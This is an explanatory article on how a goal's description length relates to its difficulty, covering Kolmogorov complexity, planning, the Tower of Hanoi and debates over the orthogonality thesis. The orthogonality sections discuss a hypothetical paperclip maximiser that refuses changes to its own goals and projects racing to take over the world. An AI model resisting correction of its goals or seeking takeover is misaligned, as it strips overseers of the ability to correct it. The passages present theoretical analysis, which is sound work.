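# How hard a goal is to describe and how hard it is to achieve, for AI agents

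## What does it mean for a goal to be simple to describe or hard to achieve?

The description length of a goal is the number of symbols or bits needed to state it in a given language. The difficulty of a goal is how many steps, or how much computation, practice or material, an agent needs to achieve it. In everyday speech, a "simple task" can mean either one that takes few words to state or one that takes little effort to do. Researchers study parts of the relation between description length and difficulty in several fields, including algorithmic information theory (the mathematics of description length), automated planning and the design of AI agents.

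The length of a goal's description doesn't determine how hard the goal is to achieve. "Switch on the lamp" is short and easy. "Type out this number", followed by 10,000 random digits that somebody reads aloud, is very long but still easy, since typing one digit per second takes a little under three hours and requires no thought. "Cure Alzheimer's disease" is only six characters longer than the lamp instruction, but laboratories have been working on it for decades.

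Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, distinguishes "complexity", which usually refers to a problem's statement and its solution, from "difficulty", which refers to getting from the statement to the solution. A task with a long description can have an easy solution, and a few simple rules, such as those of a game, can lead to extremely intricate solutions.

### Agents, goals, plans and policies

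An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. This is close to the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists that definition alongside six later ones, most of which add a requirement, such as autonomy or the ability to plan.

A household robot in a flat with a lamp is an example of an agent. Its environment is everything it acts on, such as the furniture and wiring, and the rules for how its actions change things, such as the fact that pressing the switch closes the circuit. A goal is a condition to bring about or a quantity to make large, stated without specifying the method. Here the condition is that the lamp is on, which doesn't specify how the robot should use its wheels or arms. Some goals can be met to different degrees. If the owner wants a bright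 room and a small electricity bill, a yes-or-no condition isn't enough. The owner needs a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, such as one point for each hour of light after dusk minus two points for each kilowatt-hour.

A plan is a particular sequence of actions, such as driving forward three metres, turning left, raising the arm and pressing. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, the robot might turn if the switch is out of sight, drive towards it if it is in sight but out of reach, press it if it is in reach and the lamp is off, and stop if the lamp is on. If the robot starts a metre further to the left, following the plan will make it press bare wall, but following the policy will still turn on the lamp.

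Plans and policies can also differ greatly in length. The plan for the dictated number is a list of 10,000 specific keystrokes, while the policy is "press the key for the digit you just heard". Hernández-Orallo describes nearly the same case, an environment that emits a patternless stream of symbols and rewards the agent for copying each one. The task is easy, even though the correct sequence of actions is as complex as the stream. This is one of Hernández-Orallo's reasons for measuring policies instead of action sequences.

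### Measuring the length of a description

Counting the characters in a goal's description is a crude way to measure its complexity, because wordy writing can make any goal look complicated. The standard alternative is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x and then halts.

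A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first 10,000 digits of π look random but also have low complexity, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. Truly random digits have no such short program. A decimal digit carries about 3.32 bits, so 10,000 of them carry about 33,219, and a counting argument shows that a program can rarely use far fewer. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one number, so fewer than one in a million 10,000-digit numbers has a program that saves more than 20 bits.

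To apply this to a goal, we can write the goal as a program that takes a description of an outcome and returns yes or no (or a score, for a utility function). The complexity of the goal is then the length of the shortest such program. For the lamp, that program has to pick out a lamp from a description of a flat, which surely takes more than eighteen characters of code. A human reading the instruction fills in the rest from general knowledge.

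Conditional complexity accounts for such knowledge. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. The dictated number has a complexity of about 33,219 bits by itself, but given a transcript of the dictation, its conditional complexity is only the length of a short copying routine. Bédard (2025) notes in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that extra input never makes the shortest description more than a constant longer, because a program can always ignore it. The agent types the same digits whether we count them as part of the goal, which makes the goal long, or as part of the environment, which leaves only the short goal "type whatever you hear".

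All of this seems to depend on the programming language. It does, but only within a fixed margin, and the result that fixes the margin is the invariance theorem. Take any two universal languages, meaning languages in which one can write any program at all. There is a constant C such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

for every x, however long. Grünwald and Vitányi prove it with a compiler. Suppose p is the shortest Java program that prints x. Somebody writes, once and for all, a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. That translator, with p as its input, also prints x, so the LISP complexity of x exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. The length of either translator is the same whether x has ten bits or ten billion.

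The constant hardly matters for long objects, but it can outweigh everything else for a goal of a few words. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a remark by Kolmogorov that he expected reasonable languages to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A few hundred bits is about one per cent of the dictated number, but it is more than the whole length of "Switch on the lamp", which is 144 bits at eight bits a character. Kolmogorov's estimate covers only reasonable languages, and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice.

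*LT^2C^2* (2013) observes that for any sequence, some machine gives that sequence minimal complexity. Somebody could therefore design a language with a one-symbol command that means "cure Alzheimer's disease", which would make the goal about as short as any goal can be without making the disease easier to cure. Agreeing on a natural choice of description language could exclude such cases, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) lists that choice among the outstanding problems of the field. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that a statement of the form "K(a) = b", about a single object, is "not very meaningful". So a claim that one six-word goal is simpler than another is partly a claim about English. Claims about how description length grows across a family of goals, or about gaps of many thousands of bits, depend much less on the choice of language.

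Another obstacle is that no program can compute K. Bédard's proof adapts a paradox about a nineteen-syllable phrase that appears to name the smallest number that no phrase of twenty syllables or fewer can name. Suppose some program could compute K. Then a second program could check strings in turn until it found one with complexity above B, and print that string. The second program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions, plus about 2 log B bits to write down B, or about 41 bits when B is a million. Once B is large enough, the whole program is shorter than B bits, yet it prints a string that no program of B bits or fewer can print. In practice, people run a compressor such as gzip, which gives an upper limit on K but doesn't show how far below that limit the true value lies.

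A short program can also take a long time to run. Bennett (2018), in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend*, defines the logical depth of an object as the running time of its shortest program, so an object is deep if that program takes a long time to run. A string of ones is shallow because its short program finishes quickly. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program is essentially a copy of the string, and copying is fast. So even for strings, with no agent or environment involved, the length of a description and the time needed to compute the string from it vary independently.

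### What "hard" can mean

Difficulty has no single measure to set beside K, because an agent can run short of several different things.

Some goals require a long plan. A typist taking dictation always knows which key to press but has 10,000 presses to make. Other goals require a long policy, as when an operator with no directory must give the telephone number of any subscriber named. This goal fits in a sentence and each answer takes seconds, but any policy that works has to contain the whole directory in some form, because telephone numbers follow no rule that would let the operator work them out.

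Chess is hard for another reason. Its rules fill a page or two, and the goal is checkmate. As Hernández-Orallo remarks, an agent with unlimited time could compute the best move in every position, but a real agent doesn't have that time. This difficulty is called search cost, the computation or number of trials needed to find a plan or policy that works. A problem is tractable if someone could supply the computation it needs in practice.

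An agent that does not know the rules of its environment has to do part of its search by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns which actions earn the most reward. Each trial can provide very little information. A burglar facing a safe with a six-digit combination needs a plan only six digits long, but each wrong guess eliminates just one of a million possibilities, so the burglar will need about half a million guesses on average.

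A goal can also be hard to achieve because the agent lacks the materials. A contractor told to pave a motorway with platinum knows exactly what to do but has no platinum. Better plans or policies can't replace the missing platinum, although they may help the contractor find some.

Finally, some goals are impossible. Suppose three cups are on a table, one of them upside down, and the goal is to get all three upright, but each move must turn over exactly two cups. Every move changes the number of upside-down cups by two or zero. That number starts at one, so it stays odd and never reaches zero. If two cups start upside down, the same goal takes one move. The goal is worded identically in both cases, which is a reason to treat difficulty as a property of a goal together with an environment and a starting point.

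Real goals mix these. The plan for curing Alzheimer's disease might turn out to be very short, such as taking one tablet a day. Most of the difficulty would be in finding the tablet, through trials that take years, money and volunteers.

Planning researchers have sometimes mistaken one kind of difficulty for another. *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs* (2011) disputes earlier arguments that a class of planning problems must be intractable because its shortest plans are exponentially long (roughly, they double in length with each small addition to the problem). Nobody can write out such a long plan quickly, but its length doesn't show whether an agent would have trouble working out the steps.

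### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is the standard example of a problem where the plan is long but easy to find. The mathematician Édouard Lucas published the puzzle in 1883, and researchers now also use it to test language models. It has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, which start on peg 1 in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. Each move takes the top disc from one peg and puts it on another, and a larger disc may never lie on a smaller one. The goal can be described in one line, which is to move all n discs to peg 3.

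Let m(n) be the smallest number of moves needed to solve the puzzle with n discs. Grinberg (2026), in *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics*, derives the value in two steps. The first is a method that moves the n − 1 smaller discs to peg 2, the largest disc to peg 3, and then the smaller discs on top of it. Any disc can lie on the largest one, so moving the smaller discs is the same puzzle with one disc fewer. The method therefore takes m(n − 1) + 1 + m(n − 1) moves.

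The second step shows that no method does better. The largest disc has to move at some point. Before its first move, the smaller discs must all have left peg 1, and they must all stand on one peg, or the largest disc would have nowhere to go. Getting them there takes at least m(n − 1) moves. At the moment of the largest disc's last move, the smaller discs again all stand on one peg, and they still have to cross to peg 3, which takes at least m(n − 1) more. Hence

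m(n) = 2m(n − 1) + 1.

With no discs there is nothing to do, so m(0) = 0. The sequence runs 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, and the formula is m(n) = 2^n − 1. It holds for n = 0, and if it holds for n, then the next value is 2(2^n − 1) + 1 = 2^(n+1) − 1, so it holds for every n.

| Discs | Fewest moves | Time at one move a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 12 days |
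| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 585 billion years |

The goal for 20 discs has as many characters as the goal for 10 when the numbers are written as digits, but its shortest plan is 1,025 times as long.

The policy stays short for any number of discs n. On odd-numbered moves, the agent moves the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction (1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 if n is even, the opposite way if n is odd). On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. Grinberg also proves that if the move number can be divided by 2 exactly k times, that move shifts the (k+1)th-smallest disc. Move 12, for example, is divisible by 2 twice, so it shifts the third-smallest disc. An agent can therefore work out which disc is due at any point in a million-move plan without going through the earlier moves.

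How much an agent has to search depends on its method. In the Tower of Hanoi, twenty discs can stand in 3^20 positions, about 3.5 billion, so exploring them blindly would take a long time. Somebody who solves the puzzle with three discs by hand and notices that the largest disc moves once, in the middle, can apply that pattern to twenty discs with almost no further searching. The planner in *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) exploits the same structure using macros, which are short names for sequences of actions or other macros. It builds nine macros for each disc, defining each set in terms of the set for the next smaller disc. This lets it solve the puzzle in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of discs.

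Some planning problems probably have only long plans that stay long even when abbreviated with macros. According to *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014), if every solvable problem in STRIPS, a standard planning language, had a plan with a reasonably short macro form, then the polynomial hierarchy, a large structure in complexity theory, would collapse. Most theorists think such a collapse is very unlikely.

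In the cases above, the length of a goal's description doesn't determine how hard the goal is to achieve. One question is whether we can infer anything about difficulty from description length in general, and if so, about which kind of difficulty. The other question concerns side effects, the changes an agent makes to the world that its stated goal neither requires nor forbids. The Tower of Hanoi leaves almost no room for side effects, because there are only discs on the table and the goal specifies where each one must end up. A flat leaves plenty of room for them, because a goal like "Switch on the lamp" doesn't mention the vase between the robot and the switch or the person asleep in the room.

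## Can a capable agent pursue any goal that can be stated?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence rules out almost no goals. Intelligence would rule out a goal, for reasons unrelated to difficulty, if any machine intelligent enough to run a factory were too intelligent to care about paperclips. No capable agent would then pursue the goal "make as many paperclips as possible", even though it would be easy to state and carry out. Bostrom (2012) introduced the term "orthogonality thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will*. In his formulation, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", and Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly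 every point.

### Which goals the thesis leaves out

By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use this skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of π forever. Bostrom also uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is about which agents are logically possible, and Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might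 still be hard in practice.

Bostrom allows some exceptions, several of which concern the size of the goal. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for very complex motivations. Even an intelligent agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to matter. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the point about memory much further. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat and cold, but it can't want a job because it has no concept of one. A superintelligent agent is also smaller than the world it lives in, so some concepts will be too large for it. The post concludes that this kills the thesis "stone-dead", at least for goals that an agent represents internally. That seems too strong, since Bostrom had already excluded agents that are too simple for their goals.

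Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, defends the orthogonality thesis but concedes that it is false if "taken literally". An agent that wants to be an idiot won't stay intelligent for long. An agent also couldn't function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe or five years to check each time. Armstrong therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal that is "of feasible complexity" and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

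"Feasible complexity" covers both description length and running time, and a goal with a short description can still take too long to check. "Type digit number 10^30 of π" takes a few words to state and a single keystroke to carry out, but no existing computer could check the answer within five years.

Armstrong's main argument starts from AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that can be given any utility function. No computer can run AIXI, and even its computable variants need impossible amounts of computing power. But suppose such an agent had a goal G and tried to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G. If it could succeed, then a practical agent with goal G is possible. Anyone who thinks no such agent is possible must therefore also think that the ideal designer would fail, that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build one,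 that no training or evolution could produce one, and that a rich society devoted to G could not achieve it. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary. As Armstrong says, they all follow from the single claim that the agent is impossible, so they show how much a critic has to believe, but they don't prove the critic wrong.

### Aliens who pay for paperclips

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also needn't be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and pursuing the goal is no harder than the computation the goal itself requires.

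The argument begins by supposing that aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces a lot of them. Neither problem is especially hard. We would still eat, and we would do research first if that led to more paperclips later.

An agent that simply wants paperclips has the same two problems. Let N(π) be the expected number of paperclips from policy π. If the humans care only about money, they rank policies by 1,000,000 × N(π). The unpaid agent ranks them by N(π), which gives the same order, so if the humans can manage the search, an equally able agent can too. The strong form would be false if an agent could only want paperclips by having a mental defect that kept it from seeing how pointless they are, because a bribed mind without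 the defect could then be much more intelligent than that agent.

Armstrong makes a similar argument about a person held at gunpoint, who will work hard at almost any task and doesn't become less intelligent because of the threat. If we combine the gunman and the victim into one program, that program pursues the gunman's goal. The gunman part can be quite stupid, since it only has to recognise whether the victim is meeting the goal. The construction therefore works for any goal that is easy to check.

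In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor broadly accepts the argument from the bribe but points out that it replaces a strange desire with a strange belief. Beliefs change as an agent learns, so if the bribed humans became more intelligent, they would revise their opinions about which actions the aliens were likely to reward, and eventually about what counts as a paperclip. Taylor takes this as a hint that desires also shift as intelligence grows. The bribe shows that an agent can pursue paperclips competently at a given level of intelligence, but not that it would keep doing so as it became more intelligent.

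### A hash of the universe

The Arbital article also describes two goals that no bribe would help us achieve. One is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. This is a contradiction, so it is impossible in every environment, whereas the three-cup puzzle is impossible only from some starting positions.

The other is to make the SHA512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that scrambles any data into a 512-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a chosen number except by trying inputs one by one. Some state of the universe may well have a hash of zero, so the goal isn't contradictory, but we would have no idea how to bring such a state about, however much the aliens paid.

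The hash goal can be stated in 21 words of English. It is also short as a program, because SHA512 fits in about a hundred lines of code and the rest is a test for zero. A program that could find and count the paperclips in a description of the universe's quantum state would surely be much longer. So the goal that nobody can achieve has the shorter description of the two.

The orthogonality thesis can't explain this difference, because it assumes that the goal is tractable. Under that assumption, a capable agent can pursue the goal about as well as anyone could. The thesis doesn't identify which goals are tractable, and the hash shows that a goal can be short to state and still be intractable. One item on Armstrong's list of extraordinary claims is true for the hash, since a rich society devoted to the goal could not achieve it.

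An agent could still try to achieve an intractable goal. People spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible. A commenter on Taylor's essay noted that humans often have goals beyond their abilities. So if "pursue" means only "try to achieve", the goal doesn't have to be tractable, but the agent does need enough memory and understanding to hold it. The strong form is about how good the agent is at achieving the goal. An agent that wanted the zero hash would be no worse at getting it than a human bribed to find it, and the human would fail.

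Arbital also excludes goals such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. Such goals prescribe how the agent must think, whereas a goal in the sense used here leaves the method open.

### Continuing to want the goal

Arbital's definition of a goal's tractability covers only the "object-level" search for actions in the outside world that achieve the goal. An agent that wants paperclips and can rewrite its own code also has to make sure that it keeps wanting them, and that any successor it builds wants them too. The article deliberately leaves these problems out.

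"Tractability" here excludes the difficulty of continuing to want a goal, because including it would make the thesis true by definition. Suppose researchers found that every machine able to run a factory lost interest in paperclips as soon as it could modify itself. That should count against the thesis. But under the broader definition, a defender could answer that paperclips had turned out to be an intractable goal, and no discovery could refute the thesis. Under the narrow definition, any special difficulty in continuing to want a goal is evidence against the thesis.

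Yudkowsky expects no such difficulty, and he explains why with a story about Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders. In the same way, an intelligent paperclip maximiser would refuse to turn itself into something kinder, because it would then make fewer paperclips. One commenter on the article objected that this shows only that such agents will try to preserve their goals, which might require giving up some intelligence.

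Researchers have designed agents that can reason about their own code and keep whatever utility function the designer chooses. As of early 2017, the computing time of the most recent designs was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reason about. If we take that to mean 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 10 would need about 10^308 steps. These designs are good evidence that a stable paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but we can learn little from them about how much computing time a practical one would need.

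Yudkowsky put 99% confidence on the thesis, and proposed counting it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the comments that 99% was far too high, and that the thesis as written required the efficiency gap to shrink towards zero as agents improve.

One of Christiano's possible counterexamples depends directly on the goal's length. If a goal takes up a ten-millionth of one per cent of a system's memory and internal communication, small parts of the system can't each consult it, so the goal can guide behaviour only on a larger scale. If even the small-scale behaviour has to reflect the goal, a system with a more complex goal has to do at least slightly more work. An agent could shorten a long goal by referring to it indirectly, as in "I want whatever is written in the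 envelope over there", but even that reference may be longer than the simplest goals.

A small loss of productivity might not matter much. Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world, where luck typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two. A project that is 5% less productive would still win about 48% of the time. He calls such a loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He worries more that people will mistake an approach that is 0.0001% as effective as its rival for one that is 10% as effective.

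Taylor reads the strong form as the claim that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. Taylor objects that some goals can reuse parts of the mind that pursues them. For example, a mind that already represents the world in terms of certain mathematical structures needs little extra code to value those structures. In the notation of conditional complexity, K(goal | mind) can be much smaller than K(goal), so some combinations of mind and goal are more natural than others.

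This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, but a weaker one to the claim that a goal adds no extra complication. The shortest program for two objects together is at most slightly longer than their two shortest programs combined, so sharing code can make an agent shorter than that sum but can't make it much longer. It is still unclear whether the code for intelligence can accept any goal as a separate part.

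### Designs that can't swap goals

Many existing systems can't pursue every goal that can be stated. The blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where for any goal someone could build an agent that pursues it, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates.

An agent has runtime orthogonality if it keeps a model of the world, a planner and a reward function as separate parts. The planner uses the model to predict what each action would lead to, and the reward function ranks the predictions. A new goal only requires a new reward function. But planning every step from scratch takes a great deal of computation, so engineers often train a policy instead. The policy takes much less to run, but it may be useless for any other reward. In the extreme case, training preserves only the facts that matter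 for the original reward, and the agent can't recover the rest.

A small change in a goal's description can require a lot of new training. Changing "Switch on the lamp" to "Switch on the radio" replaces one word, but a robot trained to switch on lamps may have to practise from scratch, and may never have learned to recognise a radio.

Commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis was always about design, and the post explicitly discusses only the runtime kind. The design claim, that for every goal there is a possible agent that pursues it, doesn't imply the runtime claim, that there is an agent that can pursue every goal. Arbital gives an example of an inflexible design, AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI that can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and can't easily take on the goal of making diamonds. Another commenter suggested that foundation models,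 the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, fall in between, because they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which roughly means any goal a human might have.

### Which goals would survive competition

The most recent dispute is about which agents are likely to arise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that the pseudonymous blogger lumpenspace published in April 2026, concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But it argues that we shouldn't expect an agent that keeps improving itself to hold on to a "semantically thin" goal it happened to pick up in training. A thin goal is a fixed, narrow target, such as the number of paperclips.

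lumpenspace argues that thin goals are a burden to maintain. As the agent's understanding of physics changes, it must keep translating "paperclip", a rough human concept, into its new picture of the world. It must keep treating the goal as final even after discovering that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It must also compete with agents that aim directly at becoming more capable and have none of these burdens. Over time, lumpenspace expects agents that value intelligence itself to win. The essay's evidence is mostly human history, in which drives for status and exploration have led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

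Taylor also raises the translation problem and knows of no satisfactory solution. Before the essay, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argued in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that very capable AI systems in a highly competitive environment might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar point about biology, that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive.

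Several commenters answered that lumpenspace was attacking a claim the thesis doesn't make. Even the strong form is about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. Competition obviously favours some goals over others, they said, and people can accept the thesis and still agree with that. This seems right as a reading of Arbital, which describes the thesis as a claim about the space of possible designs. That reading doesn't settle whether lumpenspace is right about the agents that will actually arise.

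One commenter pointed to ants, which are enormously successful without being very intelligent, and suggested that competition between AI agents might favour huge numbers of simple ones that copy themselves quickly. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with humans to control the future, and would lose if they were. The objection Lumpenspace calls "the real crux" is that an agent with a thin goal might win early and eliminate its rivals before selection could act. The essay's answer is that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unknown threats, and that intelligence would help with all of these. But a paperclip maximiser could have that intelligence and use it to protect its paperclips.

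So far neither side has much evidence. Lumpenspace lists observations that would count against the essay, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or agents with narrow goals that routinely beat agents built to increase their own intelligence. Even if lumpenspace is right, a goal's shortness would not put it at a disadvantage. The goal that lumpenspace expects to win, "become more intelligent", is as short as "make more paperclips".

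## Does a simple goal have a simple solution?

A simple goal has a simple solution in one sense. If the goal has a short description and there are finitely many possible outcomes, at least one of the best outcomes also has a short description, not counting the description of the possibilities. The short proof uses exhaustive search, so the description it yields is usually useless to anyone who wants to bring the outcome about.

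### The bound

Let S be a finite set of outcomes that some program can list, and let U be a utility function that some program can calculate. The scores are whole numbers or fractions, so a computer can compare any two of them exactly. We can then build one program out of three parts:

- the shortest program that lists S, which takes K(S) bits;
- the shortest program that calculates U, which takes K(U) bits;
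- a fixed routine that goes down the list, scores each outcome, keeps the best one so far, replaces it only when a later outcome scores strictly higher, and prints whatever it holds at the end.

The list is finite, so the routine finishes, and it prints the first best outcome on the list. Call that outcome x\*. The routine is the same for every S and U, so its length is a constant c. (Each part also has to mark its own end, but the usual definition of K already requires that.) The whole program prints x\*, and the shortest program for x\* can't be longer, so

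K(x\*) ≤ K(S) + K(U) + c.

A yes-or-no goal is the case where every score is 1 or 0. The inequality is an instance of the general rule that an output's complexity is at most the input's complexity plus the program's complexity, plus a constant. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives this rule as the classical view.

Suppose S is the set of all 10,000-digit numbers. A short loop can list them, so K(S) is small. The dictated number has a complexity of about 33,219 bits. For that number to be the first best outcome, the utility function has to contain nearly all of those bits. So a simple goal can't single out a patternless outcome from a simple set.

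A simple goal can still permit a complex solution. Nearly all the numbers that satisfy the goal "type any 10,000-digit number" are patternless. The bound covers only the first of them, a one followed by 9,999 zeros, and an agent can type any of the others.

K(S) isn't always small either. A description of everything that could happen in a real flat has to include the wiring and the furniture. If the set of outcomes S is given, the bound becomes K(x\*|S) ≤ K(U) + c.

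The same argument works for policies. In a finite environment, an agent that can distinguish o situations and choose from a actions has a^o policies that pick an action from the current situation alone. If each run lasts a fixed number of steps, a program given the environment's rules D can compute every policy's expected score and print the first best one, so K(π\*|D) ≤ K(U) + c. In a maze with 1,000 squares and four directions, writing a policy as a table takes 2,000 bits, and most such tables have no shorter description. But given the map, a short program with a search routine and a way to recognise the exit is enough to describe a best policy for reaching it. The same program works in a bigger maze, whereas the table grows by two bits per extra square.

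Hernández-Orallo notes that once the environment and its rewards are given, the best sequence of t actions has a complexity of at most about K(t), because the only other information the program needs is when to stop. A best plan of a million actions can therefore be described in at most a few dozen bits, plus a constant.

This is consistent with the case of the telephone operator, whose policy had to contain the whole directory. The conditional bound treats the environment as known, and the environment includes the directory, which an operator without a copy doesn't know.

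### Complex values, simple futures and the four-colour theorem

In 2010, Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that complex values don't have to lead to a complex future. Dai imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus one far stronger desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", hypothetical matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. If the alien passed these values on to a superintelligent AI, the future would be rather simple.

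One commenter thought people more often make the opposite mistake of assuming that a complicated outcome must come from complicated values. A simple goal like "have as many offspring as possible" can lead to immense diversity, and "win at Go" leads to elaborate Go-playing programs. Another commenter replied with the bound above and concluded that no simple problem has a complex solution, because specifying the problem also specifies the solution.

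That claim was too strong, as the same commenter soon agreed. The equation sin x = 0 is simple, and every whole multiple of π solves it. If the multiplier is a patternless 10,000-digit number, the solution is just as complex. The amended claim was that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions.

Somebody then proposed the four-colour theorem as a counterexample. It takes one sentence to state: four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. But the known proofs are very complicated, and the first, from 1976, used a computer to check its many cases. The reply was that the theorem's statement plus a universal proof-finding algorithm is already a short description of a proof. The algorithm goes through all strings in order of length, runs a proof checker on each and prints the first one that passes. A proof checker fits in a few hundred lines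 of code, and the algorithm eventually stops because the theorem has a proof.

The reply is correct, but it wouldn't help a mathematician. Even if the shortest proof were only 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters, the algorithm might have to check about 10^301 strings to find it. Elsewhere in the thread, someone asked for a "simple" method of conquering any alien civilisations an AI might meet, and was told to build AIXI-tl, the computable variant of AIXI, with its limits t and l each set to a googolplex. A googolplex is easy to describe, but *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the agent's computing time as on the order of t × 2^l.

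The bound holds however long the program runs, so it gives no information about running time. We can calculate how long exhaustive search takes when the list is finite, but for some other problems with short descriptions, no computable limit on the running time exists.

### A simple goal with only complex solutions

The amended claim fails once outcomes can be infinite. Durand, Levin and Shen (2018), in *Complex Tilings*, study square tiles with coloured edges. The goal is to cover an infinite plane with copies of a finite set of tiles so that touching edges match. They construct a set that can cover the plane, but in every valid tiling, every square block n tiles wide has a complexity of at least n bits. No program can print such a tiling, because a block of that width at the centre of a computable tiling has a complexity of only about log n bits.

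The tiles do this by carrying out a computation. In the simplest version, the edge colours force each row to record one step of a computer's work, and columns of tiles carry a string of input bits. The computer runs all programs in parallel. If any of them prints a stretch of the input from a much shorter description, no tile fits the next position. The tiling can therefore continue forever only if the input contains no such stretch.

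For a finite floor, the original bound still applies. Durand and colleagues prove that a valid N × N tiling exists whose description takes little more than the bits needed to state N. But any pattern with a complexity below its own width can't be extended forever, so the infinite plane has no simple solution. An agent with a finite job can ignore the infinite case, but its problem with time remains.

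### Counting the running time

In a comment on Michele Campolo's essay about goals and description length, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes supposed, for illustration, that it takes 100 bytes of machine code to recognise checkmate, 50,000 bytes to train a chess player through self-play, and a billion bytes to store the trained network. The Kolmogorov complexity of the network is then at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program can spend a year training the network and then print it. A program that examines every line of play to the end would be even shorter, since it needs little beyond the rules and the checkmate test, but it would not make its first move within the lifetime of the universe.

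*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) considers this a failure of the classical theory. AlphaZero learned board games from the rules and a training algorithm, both simple to describe, without any human games to study. By the classical measures it therefore learned almost nothing, even though the resulting networks are large and play better than any human. The paper proposes an alternative measure, epiplexity, which limits running time. Among all models that run within the limit, it selects the one that minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it. Epiplexity is the length of that model. With unlimited time, the model can work everything out from the rules, but with a tight limit it has to store shortcuts.

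They prove a weaker result than the chess example might suggest. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. They acknowledge that this rate is far slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

An older measure is logical depth, the running time of an object's shortest program. In that simple form it is fragile, because a program a few bits longer might be vastly faster. Bennett therefore gives a refined definition with an allowance of s bits:

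D_s(x) is the shortest running time of any program p that prints x and is less than s bits longer than the shortest description of p itself.

A program that stores Byrnes's network and copies it out runs in seconds, but it is about eight billion bits long and could be compressed to about 400,000, so an allowance of a million bits rules it out. Unless some other program within the allowance is faster than the training, the network has a depth of about a year of computation.

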